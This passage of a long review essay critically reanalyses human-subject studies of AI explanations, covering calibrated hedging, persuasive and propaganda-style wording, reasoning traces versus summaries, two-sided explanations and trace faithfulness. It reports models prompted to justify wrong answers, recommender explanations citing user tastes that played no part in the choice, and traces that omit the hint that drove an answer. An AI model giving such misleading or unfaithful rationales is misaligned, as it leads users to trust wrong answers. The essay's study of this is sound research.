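With default explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities distinguished them fairly well. People also overestimated the models' accuracy, though by much less for GPT-4o-mini. Part of the overestimate may come from how the researchers selected the questions, because covering the whole range of model confidence made hard questions more common. GPT-4o-mini got 63 per cent of the selected questions right,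 compared with 85 per cent of the 5,000 they were drawn from, so people who expected its usual performance would have been too confident. This can't explain the result for PaLM2, whose accuracy was about the same on the selected questions as on the full set.

In the second experiment, the models wrote explanations that were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", at three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words, and the shortest version only stated the answer and the level of certainty. People's confidence rose with each increase in certainty and in length. But the extra text didn't help them spot wrong answers. The average AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest ones.

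Steyvers and colleagues simulated wording that always matched the model's confidence by keeping only the responses in which it happened to match. No participant saw matched wording throughout. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as a match when the model's confidence was 65 per cent or less, and "sure" when it was above 75 per cent. They chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be with new participants. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, lower than the 0.694 in the table but still above the 0.589 for default explanations.

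The prompts also changed more than the tone, because the model had to explain why it was or wasn't sure. One "not sure" explanation of a physics answer ended by endorsing a different option. A further experiment with 81 people avoided much of this problem by having GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 rewrite their default explanations in each tone. The AUC was 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM2, which is better evidence that the wording itself can help.

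Matched wording improved people's estimates but did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. A reader who knows that an answer is doubtful still may not know which other option is right. Users who can look up the answer might benefit more, but participants couldn't do this.

### Where the hedges fall

These three models are several generations old. Developers have since tried to make models' stated confidence more accurate with training methods such as reinforcement learning and imitation of better-calibrated models, but *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) still describes it as often too high.

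Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how people judge an AI's choices when it hedges about wrong ones or right ones. They showed 210 participants recordings of a puzzle game in which an AI places pieces according to a person's instructions, and asked whether the AI had picked the intended piece. When participants saw only the AI's original messages, they accepted 78 per cent of wrong placements and couldn't tell them from right ones (AUC of 0.50). The researchers then added a precise description of the piece to every message, and a hedge to the messages about wrong placements. With these changes, participants accepted 36 per cent of wrong placements and 74 per cent of right ones.

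The researchers could target those hedges so well because they already knew which placements were wrong. In another version, they based the hedges on the model's own uncertainty, which predicted errors only slightly better than chance (AUC of about 0.55). People deferred to these hedges without making better decisions, much as in the invented example of random hedging. The messages reported actions rather than reasons, but rationales could have the same problem whenever a model's uncertainty predicts its errors poorly.

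The wording of a hedge may also matter. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which Kim and colleagues showed 404 people answers with or without expressions of uncertainty. "I'm not sure, but..." made people agree with the system less often and answer more accurately. The impersonal "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant, although this doesn't establish that the two phrases differ in their effects.

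Uncertainty cues can also discourage independent checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people searched the internet less and checked links less often when the display showed uncertainty about the relations between claims. They relied instead on the model and its cues, which is safe only if those cues are accurate.

### Flawed reasoning in a confident tone

Confident wording could also make readers less likely to notice errors in the reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 people, each of whom saw one picture of a social situation, a step-by-step rationale and a moral verdict. GPT-4V wrote the original rationales. Some were left intact, and others had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers varied the tone by changing individual words, using "might" and "perhaps" in the hedged version and "definitely"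 and "it is evident that" in the confident one.

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement with verdict (1–7) | Trust in system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Tone had a significant effect on error reports (p < 0.05) but not on agreement or trust. Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording suppresses scrutiny, but some of the drop in error reports could be a drop in false alarms. The error-report percentages average 46 per cent, well below the 58 per cent average for flawed rationales, so they must include intact rationales, which had no errors to find. The drop was largest for rationales with a missing step, though, which suggests that people did overlook some real errors.

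People could also report an error without saying what it was, and some seem to have used the question to express disagreement. When the rationale was intact, 4 per cent reported an error if the verdict matched the benchmark's answer, compared with 27 per cent if it did not.

The lack of a significant effect on trust is less surprising than Park and colleagues suggest. Among readers of flawed rationales, those who missed the error gave trust ratings 1.13 points higher than those who reported one. If confident wording made an extra 10 per cent of readers miss the error, and missing it raised trust by that much, average trust would rise by only about 0.1 points. Trust ratings for the hedged and confident versions differed by 0.14 points, so tone could have affected trust in this indirect way without producing a significant result.

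Still, given the size of the experiment, an effect on trust as big as the one Sun and colleagues found is unlikely. Participants in *Seeing the Reasoning* read an explicit statement about the model's certainty and could compare several versions, whereas each of Park and colleagues' participants saw one rationale with certainty words scattered through it. Those differences may matter more than sample size. An AI's tone may also affect trust less for moral verdicts than for factual answers, since people have their own views about right and wrong.

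### Persuasive explanations and better decisions

A persuasive explanation can sound certain, use emotive language, select favourable facts or flatter the person it describes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) measured whether such explanations improved decisions. They asked 320 people to predict either whether students would pass a class or whether adults earned more than a certain income. GPT-4o supplied a prediction for each case, and three-quarters of the participants also read its explanation.

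The researchers varied the last instruction in GPT-4o's prompt, asking for an ordinary explanation, one in "a persuasive style", or one in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". Given the third instruction, GPT-4o wrote, for example, that a woman was "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". The same facts about her were available in every version, but the emphasis and arguments changed along with the tone.

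Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44), although Marusich and colleagues had expected more persuasive explanations to reduce accuracy and increase reliance. People followed the AI significantly more often with the ordinary explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03), but the difference for the persuasive style was not significant. Reliance appeared to taper off with the propaganda style, perhaps because the exaggeration put people off.

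Relying more on the AI did not improve people's decisions, because they followed more of its wrong predictions as well as more of its right ones. In an exploratory analysis, the increase came largely from the wrong predictions. People also took longer to decide after reading the propaganda version. Fewer people outperformed the AI with either persuasive style (22.5 and 23.8 per cent) than with the ordinary explanation (31.2 per cent) or the prediction alone (30.0 per cent), but these differences were not significant.

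These results don't show that persuasive wording is harmless. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, which could have taught them to discount a persuasive but unreliable adviser. Chatbot users rarely get such immediate feedback. The study also didn't test whether the differences in accuracy were small enough to ignore.

### How instructions produce a tone

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models sound too confident partly because developers train them on human preferences, and people prefer long and detailed explanations. They also suggest that after giving an answer, a model may produce text that fits that answer. Their experiments don't directly support either explanation.

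Developers can also set the tone with an instruction, without changing the model. *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Oshchepkov and Tommasel, 2026) compared four prompts for explaining music and film recommendations. The minimal prompt described only the item and the recommendation method. A second prompt added the user's profile and recent choices. The other two used the same information as the second, but one told the model to reason about the user's preferences first, and the other to write as a critic for a personalised newsletter.

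GPT-4.1-mini scored the explanations from 1 to 5. Compared with the second prompt, the critic's voice raised persuasiveness by 0.30 points for music and 0.27 for films. Transparency, or how well an explanation conveyed the reasons for a recommendation, fell by 0.07 for music and 0.12 for films. Explanations from the prompt that asked for reasoning first scored highest on transparency and accuracy.

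No people rated these explanations, and in these comparisons GPT-4.1-mini scored its own text. Its scores for persuasiveness and satisfaction were almost identical throughout, so it may not have distinguished between the two qualities.

The most worrying result came from a recommender that ignored users' tastes and suggested whatever was most popular. For music, a fixed template that gave popularity as the reason averaged 1.01 out of 5 for transparency. Explanations in the critic's voice, which could connect the same songs to the user's tastes, averaged 3.40, even though those tastes had played no part in the choice.

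## Reasoning traces, summaries and two-sided explanations

Besides setting a model's tone, developers decide how much of its reasoning users see. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic show summaries instead of full traces. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's reasoning is usually in a drop-down section that users can open or ignore. A chatbot can also write a post-hoc explanation, which may give arguments only for the answer or both for and against it.

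Reasoning traces, summaries and two-sided explanations differ in content as well as presentation. A trace can include abandoned attempts that a summary leaves out, for example, so the experiments below test the combined effect of content and framing. But they all used AI-written text, so their findings don't need to be extrapolated from human writing.

### Exam problems that readers could not check

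People who can solve a problem don't need an explanation to judge the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati therefore chose problems that participants could follow but probably not solve. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek's R1 model, four right and four wrong. Half of the problems were the same for everyone. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

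There were five groups of 25 people. Along with the problem and R1's answer, they saw one of the following:

- nothing else
- R1's full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace in under 250 words, by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini
- a one-sided post-hoc explanation in up to 250 words, by another DeepSeek model, V3
- a two-sided explanation, also by V3, with up to 250 words for the answer and up to 250 against it

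For the one-sided explanation, the researchers prompted V3 to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The objections in the two-sided version sometimes had little substance. For one integral that R1 had solved correctly, the objections were that someone might misapply a symmetry rule or get a sign wrong, not that R1 had done either.

Palod and colleagues focus on "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

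| Format | Answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 64.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 58.5% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 40.9% |

By this measure, every kind of explanation did better than no explanation. Yet the paper's introduction states that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. A footnote attributes the high baseline to participants' limited knowledge, but this does not resolve the contradiction.

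False trust also differs from the false acceptance rate. The two-sided group accepted 110 answers, 45 of them wrong, so its false trust was 45 / 110 = 40.9 per cent. It saw 96 wrong answers in total, so its false acceptance rate was 45 / 96 = 46.9 per cent. False trust falls if people accept more right answers, even if they reject no more wrong ones.

The false acceptance rate also follows from two other figures in the paper. One is recall, or the hit rate H, which is the share of right answers that people accepted. The other is accuracy A, the share of all judgements that were correct. Half of the answers were right, so accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of wrong answers that people rejected. The false acceptance rate F is therefore:

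F = 1 + H − 2A

For the full trace, this gives 1 + 0.760 − 2 × 0.604 = 0.552, or about 55 per cent.

### Telling right from wrong, and leaning towards yes

A format can raise the hit rate by helping people recognise right answers or by making them accept answers more often. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates these effects. It assumes that each answer gives the reader an impression of how right it seems, and that the reader accepts the answer if that impression is strong enough. In the theory, impressions vary in a bell curve around one average for right answers and another for wrong ones.

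Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between those two averages in standard deviations. At zero, the reader can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Bias, written c, is how far the reader's threshold for accepting lies from the midpoint between the averages. A negative c means that the reader leans towards accepting. The formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For the full trace, z(0.760) is 0.71 and z(0.552) is 0.13. Sensitivity is 0.71 − 0.13 = 0.58 and bias is −(0.71 + 0.13) / 2 = −0.42.

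| Format | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 53.8% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Full trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| Summary | 65% | 52% | 56.2% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 58.3% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The full trace and the two-sided explanation have almost the same sensitivity, but people who read the trace leaned much further towards accepting. Suppose these readers had become more cautious, until they accepted only 47 per cent of the wrong answers. With the same sensitivity, they would still have accepted about 69 per cent of the right ones, practically the same as the two-sided group. (The paper also reports both rates directly, from slightly more responses. Those figures give a d′ of 0.57 for the trace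 and 0.54 for the two-sided explanation.)

Which bias is better depends on how often the AI is right. If the acceptance rates stayed the same and nine answers in ten were right, people reading traces would judge 73 per cent of answers correctly and people reading two-sided explanations 66 per cent. If only two in ten were right, the figures would be 51 and 56 per cent. A two-sided explanation would still be safer wherever accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

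### How strong is the case for two-sided explanations?

In Palod and colleagues' results, the trace helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones at least as well as the two-sided explanation did. The results therefore don't support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, and that only two-sided explanations really help people make this distinction. In the same table, people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones with the summary than with the answer alone, although Palod and colleagues say that only the two-sided explanation did both. With the summary, people accepted 66.0 per cent of right answers and 51.0 per cent of wrong ones, against 60.4 and 54.2 per cent with the answer alone.

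The samples are too small to rank the formats reliably. If the responses are independent, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.19. The trace and the two-sided explanation differ in sensitivity by 0.04, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.6, so either could be considerably better. Neither differs significantly from the answer alone. Even the difference in bias between them could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09). Equal sensitivity with different bias is the best description of these results, but the pattern might well be different with another 125 people.

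The researchers tested for significant differences between each format and the two-sided explanation, but did not test the full trace against the answer alone. Only two differences in people's judgements were significant. The odds of a correct judgement were lower with the answer alone (odds ratio 0.72, p = 0.032), and the odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher with the one-sided explanation (odds ratio 1.73, p = 0.017). The full trace did not differ significantly from the two-sided explanation on either measure (odds ratio 1.01 for correct judgements).

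Both significant results are doubtful. The paper also gives a simple confidence interval for the difference in accuracy between the two-sided explanation and the answer alone, and it includes zero (−2.6 to 17.0 percentage points). The intervals from the main analysis are too narrow for the amount of data. Each group judged at most 100 wrong answers, so in an ordinary logistic regression the standard error of the log odds ratio can't be less than √(4/100 + 4/100) = 0.28. The reported interval for the one-sided explanation corresponds to a standard error of 0.23. With a standard error of 0.28, the p-value for the one-sided explanation would be just above 0.05, and the same correction raises the p-value for the answer alone to about 0.10.

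The two-sided explanation could also be up to twice as long as the one-sided one, and objections may lower acceptance whether or not they are sound. The commonsense experiment by Palta and colleagues partly tests this, because it included both one-sided and two-sided rationales. On Social IQa, adding the opposing rationale lowered ratings of correct and wrong answers by similar amounts (0.48 and 0.42 points), as would be expected from a pure change in bias. On CommonsenseQA, it lowered ratings of wrong answers by 0.62 points and of correct ones by only 0.21, which looks more like a real improvement in telling correct answers from wrong ones.

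### Which explanations seemed helpful

After each problem, everyone who had seen an explanation or trace was asked whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0 per cent of the one-sided explanations, 72.4 per cent of the two-sided ones, 64.0 per cent of the summaries and 56.5 per cent of the full traces. This order is close to the reverse of what the question calls for. R1 generated the trace on the way to its answer, whereas a different model wrote the one-sided explanation afterwards. (Whether a trace is itself a faithful account is a separate matter.)

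Participants accepted wrong answers more often when they found the reasoning trace helpful. They accepted 43 of 51 wrong answers when they called the trace helpful and 11 of 49 when they called it unhelpful. With two-sided explanations, the difference was much smaller and in the opposite direction. Participants accepted 30 of 66 wrong answers when they called the explanation helpful and 15 of 30 when they called it unhelpful. These counts are inferred from the published percentages.

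People rated how helpful a trace was after judging the answer, and someone who has just rejected an answer has little reason to praise the reasoning behind it. The ratings therefore don't show that finding a trace helpful makes people gullible. Still, a company that collected only these ratings would choose the one-sided explanation, even though people accepted more wrong answers with it than with any other kind.

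### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

Before seeing R1's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might work it out with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table gives the share of correct judgements and, in brackets, the number of responses inferred from the published percentages.

| Format | Knew it | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
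| Answer only | 80.0% (35) | 47.4% (97) | 46.7% (60) |
| Full trace | 63.6% (11) | 61.7% (94) | 58.9% (95) |
| Summary | 79.2% (24) | 51.8% (83) | 57.0% (93) |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% (13) | 61.0% (105) | 51.2% (82) |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% (13) | 64.0% (89) | 56.7% (90) |

Palod and colleagues recommend summaries for people who know the subject and two-sided explanations for people who are unsure. The first recommendation is based on very few responses. The two-sided explanation had the best result among people who thought they might solve the problem, but the full trace did slightly better among those who thought they couldn't.

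The groups also differed before they saw any explanation. People in the answer-only group claimed to know the solution almost three times as often as people in the two-sided group, and they were usually right about the AI's answer when they did. This makes the answer alone look better than it should in the overall results. On problems where people didn't claim to know the solution, accuracy was 47 per cent with the answer alone and 60 per cent with either the full trace or the two-sided explanation. The experiment was designed around these problems, and on them the trace seems to have been informative after all. But 47 per cent is slightly worse than guessing, so bad luck in the answer-only group probably accounts for part of the gap.

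### Full traces and summaries on law school questions

Fernandes and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in which people had to solve the problems themselves. The 559 participants, all in the United States, answered ten logical reasoning questions like those in the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They had to ask a chatbot about each question at least once. One group saw only the chatbot's answer, another saw a full reasoning trace followed by the answer, and a third saw a summary of the reasoning with the answer. The researchers chose questions on which the models scored 5 out of 10. They registered their predictions in advance, including that any kind of trace would improve people's scores.

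| Measure | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly (of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| How interesting and exciting it was to use (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |

The summary made no detectable difference to scores (p = 0.64). The sample was large enough to make this result informative, with a 95 per cent confidence interval running from a loss of about 0.4 questions to a gain of about 0.2. However, summaries raised trust (d ≈ 0.3) and made the chatbot more enjoyable to use. Both groups used GPT-5, so differences between models can't explain these results. The summaries were OpenAI's own, unlike those in the exam study.

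People who saw full traces scored 0.72 points lower than those who saw only answers (d = 0.54). This difference is substantial, but the traces may not have caused it. GPT-5's raw traces are not available, so this group used a much smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. The two models scored the same on the ten questions, but they may have differed in how clearly they wrote or how they handled follow-up questions.

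This group also had to click a button to see the answer after the trace. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have helped because it encouraged people to think for themselves. But it also let them move on without seeing the answer. (Sun and colleagues found no detectable effect of display timing, though their groups were small.) The experiment therefore shows only that one system with long traces did worse than another without them.

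The full-trace group also overestimated its score the most, because its members solved fewer problems but gave almost the same estimates as the answer-only group. In all three groups, people's estimates were almost unrelated to their real scores (correlations of 0.07 to 0.10). No format detectably improved how well people's confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones.

Fernandes and colleagues suggest that traces make the chatbot more enjoyable and that people mistake this enjoyment for their own competence. In their statistical model, enjoyment predicted overestimation, but trust no longer did once they accounted for enjoyment. If this explanation were right, the traces should have raised both enjoyment and people's estimates of their scores, but they raised only enjoyment. Enjoyment may instead predict overestimation because people who enjoy using a chatbot tend to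 be optimistic about their results.

Participants' comments show that they used the same text in different ways. In the full-trace group, 35 per cent mainly took the chatbot's answers, and 21 per cent worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the chatbot's reasoning. In the summary group, the figures were 28 and 29 per cent. About a tenth of the full-trace group found the trace a burden, and some asked the chatbot to shorten it.

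### Giving the trace more structure

A developer could also keep the full reasoning but organise it better. Lim and colleagues compared six ways of organising it in the experiment with planted errors, published in September 2026. The details of their results are more favourable to traces than a first reading, which might suggest that traces do not help people evaluate AI output.

| Format | Overall favourite | Errors located | False alarms |
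|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Ordered subproblems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| Majority answer from several traces | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |

People found nearly every planted error when the reasoning was plain step-by-step text. The study compared ways of presenting reasoning, and the advantage of plain text over a plan is too large to be easily explained by chance. It doesn't show whether people judge answers better with a trace than without one, because they can't look for a faulty step without a trace.

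The reported conflict between what people like and what helps them is weaker. Of the 50 participants, 13 chose the plan as their favourite and 11 chose plain text. Plain text also received the highest ratings for ease of understanding and for how much people would rely on it. There were also few false alarms. Each person judged each format only once in this task, so a rate of 7.7 per cent means at most three false alarms, and 19.2 per cent means five.

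*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) found a clearer gap between ratings and performance. One version of the explanations split each solution to a mathematical word problem into self-contained steps, with labels for goals, premises and results, and let users click to see which steps depended on which. Of the 80 participants, 37 used this version and 43 saw ordinary step-by-step text. Each participant judged four solutions, two of which were wrong.

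On seven-point scales, people rated the structured version higher for usefulness (5.83 against 5.43) and ease of use (6.09 against 5.69). Both differences were significant only in one-sided tests, which look for a difference in the predicted direction. But people judged 62 per cent of the structured solutions correctly, compared with 68 per cent of the ordinary ones, a difference that was not significant. The data make an improvement in accuracy of more than about 5 points unlikely. The structured solutions were about three times as long, which may have offset any benefit from the layout.

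### Explanations with sources and contradictions

If two-sided explanations mainly make people more cautious, people need something else to help them identify wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether links to sources could do this. They gave 308 Americans eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI system called Theta answered half of them correctly. Each answer appeared alone, with a one-paragraph explanation from ChatGPT, with three links to real web pages, or with both. Every participant saw each of these four versions once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

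The share of people who gave the same answer as Theta can serve as an acceptance rate, which allows the same signal detection analysis.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

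Sensitivity is negative in the first two rows because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. They changed bias much more than sensitivity, and the small increase in sensitivity could easily be chance. Sources raised sensitivity by 0.48, about three standard errors. Adding an explanation to the sources pushed people back towards agreeing, including with wrong answers.

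People rated the explanations about equally well whether the answer was right or wrong. When Theta gave no sources, explanations raised the average rating for how well it justified its answer from 2.58 to 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right, and from 2.81 to 5.51 when it was wrong. For right answers, explanations also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 71 to 28 per cent.

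Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who saw links but did not click and 19.5 per cent when there were no links. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be that careful people click more. The links were also all real and relevant, unlike some that chatbots provide.

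Kim and colleagues also noticed that 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7 per cent of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent of the time when it was consistent (p = 0.002). Some participants mentioned the contradictions in their comments. But the contradictions occurred naturally and in only three questions, and as in the experiment with invalid explanations of headlines, those answers may have been less believable to begin with.

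## Why readers mistake a convincing rationale for a faithful one

Readers can spot a contradiction in a rationale, but they can't tell from the text alone whether it describes how the model reached its answer. Yet in the experiment with exam problems, the explanations that people most often called helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer were written afterwards by a different model.

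### From "so" to a process

Suppose the trace for the walking question reads: "The survey covered 2,000 adults. Walkers fell asleep 12 minutes sooner. So the answer is yes." A reader could get from the word "so" to a belief about the model in five steps.

| What the reader does | In the walking example | Tested with AI rationales? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads "so" or "because" as a link between statements | The yes follows from the 12 minutes | No, only with human-written sentences |
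| Joins the links into a chain | Survey, then 12 minutes, then yes | Only through readers' comments |
| Assumes that each sentence the model wrote depended on the same links | Without the earlier sentences, the model would have written something else | Yes, by deleting sentences |
| Takes the chain for the process behind the answer | The model answered yes because of the survey | Only with ratings and weak measures of faithfulness |
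| Expects the model to behave accordingly | Without the survey, the model would not answer yes | Yes, by having people predict a model's answers |

The inference can go wrong even if the survey does support the answer, because the model may have answered yes for another reason.

People readily infer causes from short sentences about made-up substances, but no experiment appears to have tested whether adding or removing "so" in a reasoning trace changes which sentences readers think depend on which. There is some evidence that readers look for a chain of reasoning. In *When the Chain Breaks*, four participants diagnosing errors in traces struggled to connect premises to conclusions when the reasoning branched, backtracked or included corrections. Others didn't try to follow the whole chain and went straight to the initial plan, the key assumptions or repetitive passages.

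Some researchers also treat rationales as faithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers on reasoning traces. In 217 of them, a method or a safety argument relied on the trace as an account of the model's internal computation. The share was higher in medical AI, at 14 of 35 papers.

People conclude that a trace explains the model's answer partly because the trace makes the answer more accurate and reads as English. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add only one word each time. The words on the board let this person continue, but they don't record the calculations between one word and the next, and some of the words could be private shorthand.

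The same paper gives the example of a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. The program needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to compute 42, but nobody would call that list an explanation of how it got 42. The program could even add ten to every number it stores and subtract ten before each calculation. Its result would still be right, but the stored numbers would mislead anyone who read them. A trace can therefore be useful without being an explanation. The example doesn't show that language models write in a private code, or how often people are misled by reading a trace in the ordinary way.

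### Deleting one sentence at a time

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a trace influenced a later one. By their definition, a target sentence t depends on an earlier sentence c if deleting c, and nothing else, makes the model write something with a different meaning in place of t:

c → t if and only if M(q, S) ≉ M(q, S without c)

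Here q is the question, S is everything in the trace before t, M(q, S) is the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means two sentences differ in meaning. The definition excludes the sentence immediately before t because the model would write it again if the researchers deleted it.

They applied this test to traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 grade-school mathematics problems that both models solved. The models always chose the most likely next word, so random variation could not change the text. Another language model scored the similarity of the old and new sentences out of 10. The researchers counted scores of 2 or lower as a change and 8 or higher as no change, and ignored those in between.

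In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question is how far he runs in total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Readers had to choose between four earlier sentences:

- "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- "First, let's understand the components here."

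The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model started to write about what it should find first. The restatement looks like the obvious choice because it contains the number.

Eighty native English speakers with university degrees each answered 50 such questions. They saw the start of the model's new sentence as a hint, and the best performers earned a bonus. On average they chose the right sentence 29.0 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The best score was 48 per cent. Technical background, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no detectable difference.

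The average combines opposite results for the two models. People were right 37.8 per cent of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9 per cent for Qwen3. Guessing would give at least 25 per cent, so people did clearly better than chance on the DeepSeek-R1 questions but worse than chance on the Qwen3 questions, where the text seems to have drawn them towards the wrong sentences.

These results show how other people would probably do on the same 50 questions, but not how anyone would do on different ones. If the share of right answers varied between questions with a standard deviation of 25 points, which seems plausible, the overall average would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the 29 per cent would be indistinguishable from chance. The difference between the models would have a standard error of about 7 points and would probably still be distinguishable from zero.

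Levy and colleagues also checked whether a group does better than its members. On 25 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer. These majority choices were right on 10 questions, or 40 per cent, as the body of the paper reports. The abstract gives 42 per cent, which is impossible with 25 questions. The majority choices were more accurate than the average individual, but guessing would do at least as well about 7 per cent of the time. The paper describes the consensus as a "shared illusion", which is too strong for so few questions.

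The test also leaves out the links that readers can see most easily. The word "so" usually refers to the sentence just before it, which is the only one the method can't test.

### Does the answer rest on the deleted sentence?

One objection is that deleting a sentence shows whether it affects what the model writes next, but not whether the model's answer depends on it. The researchers compared only the next sentence, so they did not measure whether any deletion changed the final answer. Several of their examples support the objection.

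In one problem, a model has to work out the total price of 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60 per cent of that price. The model correctly arrives at $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" Most readers thought this question depended on the sentence that works out the discounted price, but the influential sentence was the opening "Okay, let's see." Without that opening, the model stated the total without checking it. The deletion affected whether the model double-checked, while the $64 itself depends on the discounted price.

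In another example, the target sentence is "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." After the deletion, the model began to calculate 25 per cent of 16 by multiplying by 0.25. The scoring counted this as a change, although both routes lead to 4.

The method can also miss a premise that the answer needs. In a problem about sheep, the target sentence multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by four. Most readers chose the sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, and the test counted their choice as wrong. But the trace repeats that fact just before the target, and the original problem states it too, so the model could still use it after that sentence was deleted. Barez and colleagues describe a similar difficulty inside the model, where blocking one route to an answer may change nothing if other routes remain. They also point out that a trace with a missing sentence may be unlike anything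 the model would write, so its output may change because the text is unusual and not because the information is gone.

Other tests measure more directly what an answer depends on. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, took cases in which a planted hint had changed a model's answer but a judge found no mention of the hint in the trace. They replaced the entire trace with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. With two larger models, the share of answers that changed ranged from almost none to 72 per cent, depending on the model, the questions and the hint, so only some answers needed the trace. But the test doesn't distinguish between parts of the trace, and it involved no readers.

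The objection is therefore largely right. The instructions told participants exactly what to predict, so they didn't fail just because they understood the question differently. Their failure shows that people can't easily tell from reading a trace how its sentences influence what the model writes next, but not that they are wrong about which facts the answer depends on.

A better experiment would test, over many runs, which sentences of the reasoning trace change the final answer when deleted, and ask readers to guess which ones do. It would also need harder problems, because a model that can multiply 3, 3 and 60 without a reasoning trace may give the same answer whichever sentences are deleted.

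### Ratings of faithfulness

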